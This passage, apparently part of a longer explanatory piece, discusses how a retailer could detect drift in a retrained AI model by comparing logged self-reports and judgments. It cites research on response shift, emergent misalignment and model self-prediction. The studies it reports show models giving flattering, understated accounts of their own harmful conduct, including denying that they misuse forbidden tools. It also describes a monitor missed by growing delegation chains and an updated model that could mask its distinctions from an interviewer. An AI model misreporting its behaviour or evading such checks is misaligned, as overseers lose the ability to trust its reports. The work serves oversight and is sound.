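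When the retailer finds no significant change, it should report how large a change it could have missed. A test has an 80% chance of catching a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 questions put separately to each model, that is roughly 14 points, so the test could easily miss a 10-point fall. Kaplan reports null results as bounds, for instance that with reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the clean one.

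Testing many topics also makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer tests 20 independent topics and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Averaging the topics into one score can hide drift that is confined to a few of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the score across seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, which was within noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions to retest the two dimensions that had moved most. This time self-interest fell by 12 points, which was still clear but smaller, as one would expect after picking a topic because it looked bad.

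### Errors that both models share

Asking more questions does not reduce an error that pushes every answer the same way. Suppose both models understate by 10 percentage points how often they would mislead a customer. If the true rate is 20% for the original model and 35% for the updated one, they report 10% and 25%. Both reports are too low, but the 15-point difference between them is correct.

Comparing the two models' answers works only if the error in them stays the same size. If a model's reported rate is its true rate minus an understatement, then the change in the report is the change in the true rate minus the change in the understatement. Suppose the year's training raises the true rate from 20% to 35% and also teaches the model to understate it by 25 points instead of 10. The report stays at 10%, so the comparison misses the drift. If the true rate stays at 20% and the model stops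 understating it, the report doubles from 10% to 20%, and the retailer may penalize the model for reporting accurately. Experiments are needed to find out how much real models understate their rates and whether further training changes that.

A rate can't fall below zero, so a constant understatement can also hide a change. With the same 10-point error, a true rise from 5% to 12% appears as a rise from 0% to 2%, or from none to four in 200 answers, which is easy to dismiss. A true rise from 2% to 9% would not appear at all. Kaplan met the same problem at the top of the scale when a second AI judge graded replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, 97% of the clean model's replies scored 7, so the scores had hardly any room to show a difference between models. This ceiling can't explain all of the hidden drift, because the 30-point gap with reasoning off is far larger than a ceiling could hide.

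Kaplan therefore advises writing questions on which the original doesn't start at the top or bottom of the scale. For the retailer, that rules out "Would you lie to a customer?", because any well-trained model answers no every time. A question about whether to mention the fee to a customer who is in a hurry and hasn't asked leaves more room for the answers to change.

Kaplan similarly argues that the AI judge scoring the replies needn't be more capable than the model it scores, because the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. The exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Kaplan supports the argument with the finding that two samples from one model show no difference, whatever errors the judge makes. That is weaker support than it looks, because the judge could still treat the updated model's new style of reply differently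 from the old one.

Kaplan's results include an error that doesn't cancel when the clean and contaminated models are compared. The judge that labelled medical advice caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful, and it never labelled a correct answer harmful. With reasoning off, it marked 54% of the most contaminated model's answers as harmful. If it missed harmful answers from that model at the same rate, the true figure was about 70%. The clean model would score near zero either way, so the measured change would be almost a quarter too small.

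The comparison can't reveal a fault that the original model already had. If the original misled 30% of customers but reported misleading none, and the updated model does the same, the comparison correctly shows no drift. The retailer would be wrong to take that as evidence that the model is honest.

### Distinctions that both models miss

Some errors come from not noticing a difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a theory of these errors in which every observer, whether a model, a judge or a person, sorts situations into groups. Two situations are in the same group if the observer cannot tell them apart. The theory's one axiom is that an observer's reply depends on a situation only through what the observer perceives of it, so the observer must reply in the same way to every situation in a group.

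A model's self-report is one of its replies, so if the model can't distinguish two situations, it will give the same self-report in both. Even an honest model can't report the difference, because it has no information about it. It can only learn of the difference from an observer that can distinguish the two situations.

Several observers together can distinguish two situations if at least one of them can, so adding an observer helps only if it can tell apart two situations that none of the others can. In a worked example of Mahran's, one judge reads only the final answers to maths problems and another reads only whether the reasoning is valid. With ten possible answers and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, there are twenty possible solutions. The first judge sorts them into ten groups and the second into two, but together they can tell all twenty apart. Ten copies of the first judge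 could still sort them into only ten groups. Likewise, running the frozen interviewer a hundred times reduces the noise in its verdicts but doesn't let it distinguish any more situations.

For the retailer, take four replies to a customer who is about to buy a subscription:

- A names the cancellation fee.
- B says "terms apply" and does not name the fee.
- C does not mention the fee.
- D says that there is no fee.

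Suppose the original model can't tell A from B, because it takes "terms apply" to be disclosure, but can tell the other replies apart. Its groups are then {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Mahran treats a fine-tuned model as a new observer, so the updated model may group the replies in any way. The table shows four possibilities.

| Effect of the training | Updated model's groups | Pairs it merges | Pairs the original adds | Pairs both merge |
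|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | AB | none | AB |
| Erased a distinction | {A, B, C}, {D} | AB, AC, BC | AC, BC | AB |
| Added a distinction | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | none | none | none |
| Erased one and added another | {A}, {B, C}, {D} | BC | BC | none |

The two rows where training erased a distinction are the only ones where the original model can detect something the updated model misses. If training added a distinction, the original detects less than the updated model, as it did with the cardboard box.

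If both models fail to distinguish A from B, neither a log of old answers nor an interview can help. Someone who knows that customers overlook "terms apply" could help, and so could a model with different training, if it happens to draw that distinction. A monitor much simpler than a language model can fail in the same way. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes a detector that tracked how often an agent used each of its tools. It could not detect that the agent was delegating work down longer and longer chains, because tool counts don't reveal that. The detector also used the agent's own recent history as its reference, so the reference drifted along with the agent and the signal faded. A score measured against a frozen reference kept the signal.

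The theory also predicts which changes an interviewer can expose. If training has erased the difference between replies B and C, the original can show the updated model each reply in a separate conversation and ask a question whose right answer differs between them. The updated model has to treat the two alike, so if it always gives the same answer, it gets at least one wrong. If it answers at random, its chance of getting both right is at most one in four, and after three rounds it is at most one in 64. But an updated model that has lost no distinctions and knows how the original sorts situations can answer as though it sorted them the same way. Its replies would then not reveal any extra distinctions it makes. Mahran proves that such a strategy exists, but doesn't show that any real model would find or use it.

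The paper reports no experiments of its own, and it assumes that an observer either can or can't tell two things apart, though real perception comes in degrees. It also counts any effect an input has on a reply, including being copied into it. By that definition, a language model that can repeat its prompt already tells A, B, C and D apart. In an interview, it usually matters only which replies get the same verdict, which is a coarser grouping. The logic of combining observers still applies to verdicts, so the original's verdicts don't help distinguish two replies that each model judges alike. But the result about self-reports does not carry over. If a model can tell B from C and approves of both, a direct question about the difference may reveal it.

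An updated model's values may change while it still makes all the same distinctions. It might still recognize that C doesn't mention the fee, as it did in January, but now approve of the reply. The original model's ability to notice the omission adds nothing here, but its January verdict is useful because it shows that the two models disagree about a reply they both understand. The limit on self-reports also applies only to situations the model meets separately. Showing it A and B in one message creates a new situation, and its grouping of the separate replies doesn't determine how it will respond. The retailer can therefore show both replies to each model and ask whether a customer would learn the same thing from both.

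## Studies of people who rate themselves before and after a change

The logged-answer check has the same design as many studies of training courses, in which people rate themselves on a questionnaire before the course (the pretest) and after it (the posttest). Researchers who used this design found that a course could change both participants' skill and the standard by which they rated themselves, and they developed ways to detect the change in standard.

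### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, set out three kinds of change in 1976. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, quote the definitions in full. In plain words:

- In real change (alpha change), the thing rated changes, while the rating scale and the concept stay the same.
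- In recalibration (beta change), the concept stays the same, but some points on the person's scale have moved.
- In redefinition (gamma change), the person comes to understand the concept itself differently.

In *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) count a change in ratings as real only after ruling out two other explanations. One is that the person has recalibrated the scale, as when someone rates a behaviour 2 out of 5 one month and identical behaviour 3 the next. The other is that the person now means something different by what is being rated. For example, someone who takes a course on "peer leadership" may come out with a different understanding of the phrase, which makes comparing the two scores virtually meaningless.

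Suppose the retailer asks its model to rate its own candour with customers, and the rating falls from 4 to 3 after an update. The updated model may disclose fewer fees, which is real change. It may disclose as many as before but apply a stricter standard for a 4, which is recalibration. Or its meaning of "candid" may have changed from telling customers what they would want to know to saying nothing false, which is redefinition. The earlier cancellation fee example could be recalibration or redefinition. If the updated model still treats silence about the fee as mildly misleading, but not enough to answer "yes", it has recalibrated. If it no longer counts silence as misleading at all, it has redefined "misleading".

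Golembiewski and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and compared the groups before and after the change. If the groups differed, people's understanding of the concept had probably changed too. But Golembiewski and Billingsley conceded in 1980 that they could not say what would count as recalibration under this method.

Bedeian and colleagues propose asking people to rate both how things are and how they would ideally be. They assume that a person uses one standard for both ratings on any one occasion, so if the ideal ratings move, the scale has moved. For each person, they fit a line

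later ideal rating = *a* + *b* × earlier ideal rating.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the scale has not moved. If every ideal rating has gone up by one point, *a* and *b* are both 1. An earlier rating of 3 for actual conditions then becomes 4 on the new scale, so a later rating of 4 shows no real change.

This method would not work for the retailer, which wants to know whether the model's ideals have changed. If the updated model's ideal salesperson is less candid than the original's, that difference may be the drift the retailer is looking for, and adjusting the January ratings to match would remove it from the results.

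### Howard's training studies

Another method is to ask people after the course to rate themselves both as they are now and as they were before it. The second rating is called a retrospective pretest or then-test. Because people give both ratings at the same sitting, they presumably use the same standard for both. If a trainee rates her listening skills 5 before a course and 5 after it, but then rates her earlier skills 3, the ordinary comparison shows no improvement and the then-test shows a gain of 2. The difference of 2 between her original pretest and her then-test is the estimated shift in her standard.

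Howard, Ralph and colleagues published five studies of the method in 1979, and Nimon and Allen (2007) summarise them in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*. The work began with a US Air Force communication workshop that was meant to make participants less dogmatic, but they rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, participants said the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

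The researchers then repeated the workshop with two groups. One group rated themselves before and after, and their ratings showed no change. The other group rated themselves afterwards, both as they were then and as they remembered being before, and 71% reported having become less dogmatic. The groups' scores after the workshop did not differ significantly, so the disagreement came from their ratings of how dogmatic they had been before it. This study alone could not show which of those ratings was right, because people might say a workshop had helped even if it had not. The retrospective group's written comments agreed with their ratings, but those were self-reports too.

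The third study therefore added an outside measure. The researchers randomly assigned women who scored as "highly feminine" on a sex-role questionnaire to a control group or to training in skills then stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness. Before and after the training, the women responded aloud to eight taped situations, and the researchers coded what they said. Training had a significant effect in 4 of 12 analyses using the ordinary comparison and in 8 of 12 using the retrospective one. Only the trained women's retrospective ratings differed significantly from their pretests. The change in the coded responses correlated more closely with the retrospective measure of change than with the ordinary one. This is better evidence than the group averages, because if every trained woman had exaggerated her progress equally, the averages would have risen but the correlation would not have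 improved. Howard and colleagues nonetheless urged caution about such correlations, because differences between two scores can be unreliable.

The fourth study repeated the finding with further questionnaires. In the fifth, students on a semester-long course in helping skills held half-hour interviews with volunteer clients before and after the course. Judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The retrospective comparison also showed improvement, but the ordinary comparison showed no overall effect.

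### Faults of the then-test

Retrospective ratings might differ from pretest ratings because people forget their original answers. Howard and colleagues tested for this in the fifth study by asking the students, after they had given their retrospective ratings, to recall their pretest ratings. On average, the recalled ratings were almost identical to the originals and differed significantly from the retrospective ones. The students had therefore not simply forgotten what they wrote, and many could explain why they now thought it was wrong. But remembering their ratings doesn't show that they accurately remembered how they had treated clients months earlier.

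People may also report improvement to please the trainer or justify their own effort, or because they assume the course must have worked and infer that they were worse before it. Agreement with judges does not rule out these biases when the training succeeds, since someone who always claims progress will then be right about the direction. A harder test would use a course that outside measures show to have failed, where an unbiased then-test should find no improvement.

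Schmitt and colleagues show how hard it can be to interpret a retrospective rating without an outside measure. They had 110 students rate their instructor after the third class of a course. Of these, 61 rated the instructor again just before the first exam, and the other 49 just after it. All of them also rated how they had felt in the first week. On three of the four scales, the ratings differed significantly between occasions, mainly because the retrospective ratings were more favourable than either of the ratings students gave at the time. This happened whether or not they had taken the exam. The students may have become stricter judges of teaching, or they may have remembered the early weeks too fondly. The study had no independent record of the teaching that could show which explanation was right.

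The study also compared the then-test with ideal ratings and with a statistical comparison of the pretest and posttest. The then-test and the statistical comparison led to fairly similar conclusions, but the ideal ratings led to different ones. If a retailer used only one method, its results might depend as much on the method as on the model.

Taking a pretest can itself change later ratings. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) describes communication training for 37 hospital employees in which the pretest clearly affected both their posttest and retrospective ratings.

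### How large the shifts are

Medical researchers met the same problem, which they call response shift, when they asked patients to rate their quality of life during an illness. According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a statistical analysis of health studies, Schwartz and Sprangers defined response shift as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means, caused by recalibration, redefinition or reprioritization. Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of what is being rated matters to the person. For example, after a serious illness, a patient may come to care more about family and less about physical strength, and so rate the same life more highly.

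*Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* distinguishes response shift from other adjustments to illness. If a patient learns to cope and her quality of life improves as a result, her higher rating is accurate. The rating includes a response shift only if coping also changed her answer in a way that the improvement does not explain.

A descriptive review with the same main title as the statistical analysis covers 150 health studies published before 2021. Of these, 130, or 87%, detected some response shift, but that count shows little because the studies tested about 32 possible effects each. False alarms add up across tests, as they did across the retailer's 20 topics, and 32 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one 81% of the time. Of all 4,868 effects tested, 793, or 16%, showed a shift. That is about three times the false-alarm rate, so real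 shifts do seem to occur, but most tests found none.

The shifts also tend to be modest. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* reviews 35 studies of cancer patients. Of the 21 that used the then-test, 19 found a statistically significant shift. In the 16 studies that reported sizes, most shifts were small or negligible, though four of these studies also reported moderate ones.

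A small shift can still matter if the real change is small too. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* examined whether allowing for response shift altered a study's results. In 61 of 89 studies, doing so altered the size or statistical significance of a change, or a decision based on it, though a decision changed in only 7. Of the 75 studies that detected a response shift, 20 showed no such impact.

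None of these percentages can be applied to language models. The patients had lived through an illness, and retraining on sales conversations may shift a model's standards much more or much less. The studies still give the retailer a reason to measure the shift and report its size, because knowing only that a shift occurred is little help in predicting whether the conclusion will change.

### Asking a model instead of a person

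The retailer doesn't need to rely on anyone's memory of January because it has the logged answers, and it may also have transcripts of what the original model told customers. But the log is a pretest, and comparing it with December's answers is the same ordinary comparison that misled the Air Force researchers. That comparison can still mislead if the standard behind the answers has changed, even when the records are accurate.

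To deal with that, the retailer can have each model judge both periods' transcripts. Suppose it gives the original and the updated model the same 100 transcripts from January and 100 from December, and asks in what share of them the customer was misled. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | January's transcripts | December's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's verdict | 10% misleading | 30% misleading |
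| Updated model's verdict | 4% misleading | 10% misleading |

If each model had judged only the transcripts from its own period, the retailer would have compared 10% with 10% and seen no change. Each row shows one model's judgments of both periods, and by either model's standard the conduct got worse. The updated model is also more lenient than the original about both sets of transcripts, as the columns show.

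In a training study, the pretest fills the top-left cell, the posttest fills the bottom-right, and the then-test, which trainees answer from memory, fills the bottom-left. No study of people can fill the top-right cell, because nobody can bring back a trainee from before the course to judge how she behaves after it. The retailer can fill it if it kept the original checkpoint. Because the original's weights don't change, earlier questions can't affect its later answers the way the pretest affected the hospital employees.

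This works only if the transcripts are comparable. If December's customers asked more about cancelling, the share of misleading replies could rise even if the model hadn't drifted. The retailer can have the original model answer December's messages too, then compare the two sets of replies. It should also remove dates and version names before either model reads the transcripts. A model told that one set came from an older version might assume that updates bring improvement, much as people assume that courses do.

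The table doesn't distinguish recalibration from redefinition. To do that, the retailer can ask both models to rate the transcripts from 1 to 7 and compare the rankings. If the updated model rates every transcript as less misleading but ranks them in the same order, its scale has probably moved. If replies that leave out the fee drop to the bottom while false statements stay at the top, it has probably redefined the word. Neither pattern shows which model's definition is better. The updated model may be right to rate more transcripts as misleading if, as with the plan that renews on the same card, it has information about customers that the original lacks.

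Reprioritization complicates a health researcher's comparison of two quality-of-life scores, though some researchers also value it as evidence of how patients adapt. For the retailer, a model that has come to put closing a sale ahead of candour has changed in exactly the way the check is meant to detect. An overall score for good service could hide that change, so the retailer should ask about selling and candour separately, and then about cases where they conflict.

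## Experiments on whether self-descriptions move when behaviour is changed

Howard and colleagues had good reason to prefer their trainees' revised ratings because judges had also listened to the trainees at work. Logged answers need the same outside check. If a model's answers don't follow its behaviour, the retailer learns very little from a match between January's log and December's replies. Researchers can test whether answers follow behaviour by deliberately changing a model's behaviour, measuring the change, and asking the model to describe itself at each stage. Of the two 2026 studies that bear most directly on the question, one found that self-descriptions followed behaviour fairly closely, and the other found that they were hardly about the model at all.

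### Models made harmful and then repaired

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful on subjects the examples didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) uses this effect to produce a change that can then be reversed.

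The researchers started with the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1: full, mini and nano. They trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Then they tried to reverse the misalignment by retraining the trivia copies on the same questions with correct answers, and the code copies on programming tasks with secure code. That made 15 models, of which three were originals, six misaligned and six realigned.

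The test of behaviour used 320 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help forging a diploma. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and only the most harmful of the ten replies to each prompt counted.

They also asked the models about themselves, without showing them any examples of their own conduct. Some questions described a hypothetical situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, one asked what the model would prefer when its actions might cause harm as a side effect. Other questions asked the model to rate itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, in four ways:

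- choosing one of the two words
- giving a number from 0 to 10
- rating from 1 to 5 how well a statement about its character described it
- answering an unrelated question in French if it was harmless and in German if it was harmful, or in some other pairing of languages and traits

The researchers averaged the four into one self-rating. Every score in the table runs from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), and each cell lists the scores for the original, misaligned and realigned models, in that order.

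| Training data and model size | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating | Share of harmful options chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.69 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.97 → 0.01 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.67 → 0.26 | 0.00 → 0.94 → 0.31 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.65 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.79 → 0.08 |
| Code, full | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.51 → 0.14 | 0.01 → 0.13 → 0.02 |
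| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.27 → 0.06 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.29 → 0.13 |

All six misaligned models rated themselves worse than their originals had rated themselves. In ten of the twelve changes across both rounds of training, the self-rating moved in the same direction as the harmfulness of the replies. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can usefully ask a model about its own safety during and after fine-tuning, alongside other tests. They add that a model capable of deception might misreport.

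The self-ratings were much less reliable after realignment. The realigned nano trivia model still scored 0.60 for harmful replies, against 0.07 for its original. But it rated itself 0.14, against the original's 0.09, and chose the harmful option 8% of the time, against 6%. Comparing its answers with a log from the original would have shown almost no difference. Much of the correlation of 0.79 comes from the wide gap between the originals and the misaligned models. Among the six realigned models alone, the correlation is about 0.4, though six models are too few to estimate it precisely.

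Part of this gap may come from counting only the worst of ten replies. If a model gives a harmful reply 5% of the time, at least one reply in ten will be harmful about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So the nano model may usually have behaved well, and its self-rating may have described its usual behaviour fairly. Such a rating could still miss a problem that matters to the retailer, whose model might mislead only one customer in twenty.

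### The weaker effect in models trained on code

The misaligned models trained on insecure code averaged 0.39 for harmful replies and 0.38 for self-rating, compared with 0.71 and 0.67 for those trained on wrong trivia answers. The difference was largest in the hypothetical choices, where the trivia models took the harmful option 90% of the time and the code models 23%. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that training on insecure code caused less misalignment. They also found that the code models often gave random or off-task replies, such as coding instructions.

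On average, the self-ratings rose roughly in proportion to the harm, but the individual code models don't fit that pattern. The mini model was the most harmful of the three (0.56) but gave itself the lowest rating (0.28). The nano model was the least harmful (0.21) and rated itself 0.35. After the repair, the mini model's replies became much less harmful, but its self-rating didn't change.

The answers also depended on the question. The full-size code model rated itself 0.51, up from 0.01, but chose the harmful option in only 13% of the hypothetical cases. A rating near 0.5 is hard to interpret, because a model answering at random would also score about 0.5, and the researchers scored ambiguous replies as 0.5. This model can't have been answering everything at random, or it would have chosen the harmful option about half the time.

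The trivia models raise a different doubt because their training rewarded wrong answers to short questions. Asked whether it is good or evil, such a model might say "evil" because "good" is the expected answer, without drawing on anything it has learned about its conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the self-ratings may be partly a learned behaviour, but argue that they still agreed with separate tests of conduct and fell again after realignment. However, training on correct answers would also remove a habit of giving wrong ones, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

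A standard questionnaire did worse than the direct questions. The researchers gave each model 36 statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about things like harm, fairness and loyalty. A score of −0.5 meant full agreement with the moral leanings that the original models claimed for themselves, and +0.5 meant the opposite. The originals averaged −0.17. The misaligned trivia models moved to +0.09, as expected, but the misaligned code models moved to −0.29. The code models' answers matched the originals' claimed values more closely than the originals' own answers did, even though their replies had become far more harmful. A retailer who had logged only these answers would have been wrongly reassured. Some of the questionnaire's statements are ambiguous, which may explain part of this result.

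### Whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

A model could give a plausible account of itself by describing how AI models usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models to predict their own behaviour and comparing those predictions with ones that used no self-knowledge.

They used nine evaluations, which covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
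- misuse of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
- breaking an airline's booking policy
- handing an airline customer over to a person
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are under threat

The twelve entries came from six labs. Six of the entries were small or mid-size models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

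Each evaluation consists of many conditions. In the test of whether the model gives up correct answers, a condition is an exam subject, such as a branch of law or medicine. The model answers 20 questions in that subject, and a simulated user then insists on a different option. The measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Separately, the researchers describe the situation to the model and ask in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 means the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly, and 0 means they give no indication of which subjects have higher rates.

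Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions couldn't distinguish between them. When it saw the actual questions, its correlation rose to +0.20. The average rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a higher correlation of +0.37.

In their main control, Blandfort and Pawar ask how often "capable AI agents in general", rather than "you", would behave a certain way, keeping the information and answer format the same. If a model knows something specific to itself, its answers about "you" should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general. They also tested how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations.

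| What the model saw | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

More information helped, but asking about "you" did not. With the exact questions in view, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. Other models' answers did better still, perhaps because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. Models' answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

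When a model was shown its own measured record on other conditions, its predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a model outside the test, reached +0.28 using the same record. The useful information was in the record, and the model that had produced it had no advantage in reading it.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know as

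1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If *r* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.95, about 10% of the measurable variation belongs to the model itself. The estimate was about 4% for exam accuracy, so a failure there is unremarkable. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's policy, where the models differed most, and direct self-reports still correlated with behaviour at only +0.01. That evaluation had just seven conditions per model, so its figure is imprecise.

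After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, predictions made with the exact questions in view still added a small amount (+0.12), mostly on demographic bias and on giving up correct answers. This could reflect self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions. The study detected no advantage for larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports beat the smaller models' by 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

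Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the final test data. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures concerned apparent self-knowledge. In the development data, models had seemed to predict themselves better than others on exam accuracy and misuse of tools, but that advantage disappeared in the final test.

### The flattering answer

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves 7 points more. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test data, so it doesn't confirm a prediction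 made in advance.

Averaged over all the evaluations, the models' direct self-reports were 19 points below their measured rates, and their answers about AI agents in general were 7 points below. Every model denied that it would ever misuse forbidden tools, and their self-reports of this behaviour were 42 points too low.

Replies to reworded questions suggest a reason. When asked "would you", a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and 72% of individual answers were exactly zero. When only the subject of the question is changed, a model tends to estimate how often the behaviour happens, and 49% of answers were zero. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether the difference between a model's two answers reflected hidden knowledge. They compared it with how far that model's behaviour departed from that of the other models and found no relation.

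A model's understatement of its own behaviour cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it stays the same size, and Blandfort and Pawar's figures show that it can vary widely between behaviours. The gap between predictions for "you" and for AI agents in general was 6 percentage points for breaking airline policy and 32 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. The understatement also depends on how incriminating the question sounds. When the researchers explained exactly how they measured the second behaviour, in effect describing it as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%.

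So if a year of retraining changed how incriminating "mislead" sounds to the retailer's model, the understatement would change too. The many zeros also bring back the floor problem. This problem is smaller for questions about AI agents in general and for forced choices, in which the model says which of two situations would more likely lead it to act badly. Forced choices correlated with behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct questions with the same information.

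### Training a model on its own record

The strongest earlier claim that models know themselves came from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. It took the result as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model knows things about itself that an outside observer couldn't learn from its past behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two doubts about this kind of evidence. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, so it's unclear whether models can introspect without it. And a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's only because the two models differ.

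Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with a better-controlled test. They measured how often each model agreed with statements in 151 categories, and how much more often it agreed when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so a model can't predict it by describing AI models in general. They then showed each model a few questions and trained it to give its own measured rate of "yes" answers to questions like them. They tested the trained models on 40 categories left out of training.

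The training itself also changed how the models behaved. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 questions out of 100, and the researchers train it to say "60". If that training pushes its real rate up to 70, its new self-description is a correct account of the model that existed before the training. To fix this, they would have to measure the model again and retrain it on the new figure, then repeat until its behaviour stopped moving. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. They ran one round, with these correlations:

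| Model | Before training, against its own behaviour | After training, against its new behaviour | After training, against the old behaviour it was trained on | How far its behaviour moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

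All four models became better at predicting themselves. The more a model's behaviour changed during training, the further apart its later scores against its old and new behaviour are. Gemma and DeepSeek hardly changed, and their two scores nearly match. Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so it partly describes the model it used to be. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, which changed most, but its published scores are 0.74 against its old behaviour and 0.93 against its new behaviour. They also say that noisy measurements lowered Llama's score against its new behaviour, which would fit 0.74 better than 0.93, so the two figures may have been swapped.

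The retailer would have trouble noticing this kind of lag. In the example above, the January log would contain "60" and December's model would also output "60", even though the real figure had risen by 10 points. The experiment deliberately taught the models a self-description, whereas the retailer's weekly updates reward sales and teach the model nothing about itself. Nobody has measured how far self-descriptions lag under such training, but nothing in it would obviously make the model update its description.

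Self-prediction can also improve just because the model's behaviour changed. After the training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama's behaviour more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could be a gain in self-knowledge. For Gemma, the same subtraction left 0.29.

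Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on Binder and colleagues' original task, in which a model predicts a property of its reply to a single prompt, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%, reproducing the earlier result. But its predictions of its own rates across the main evaluations barely changed, going from +0.18 to +0.19. The three other models showed similarly little change, so training models to predict single replies did little to help them predict how they tend to behave.

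Their tentative explanation is that while a model works on a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the coming reply, so training only has to teach the model to report it. But a rate, such as how often the retailer's model misleads customers, describes thousands of separate conversations and can't be found in any single one. Training can make a model memorize such a rate, but the model still can't work out a new one. If this is right, the retailer's model could report its rate more accurately by reading its own transcripts, though another model could read them just as well.

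### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared the overall level of a model's self-rating before and after training. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether one model could identify the situations that bring out its worst behaviour, using a correlation that doesn't depend on the overall level. Suppose the retailer's model says it would mislead 10% of customers about fees, 20% about refunds and 30% about renewals, and after an update it says 40%, 50% and 60%. Every answer has risen by 30 points, but the correlation between its answers and any fixed set of measured rates is the same. The logged-answer check looks for changes in level, so it could still work despite a correlation of +0.04, though that correlation does suggest the retailer can't use the answers to identify which customers to worry about.

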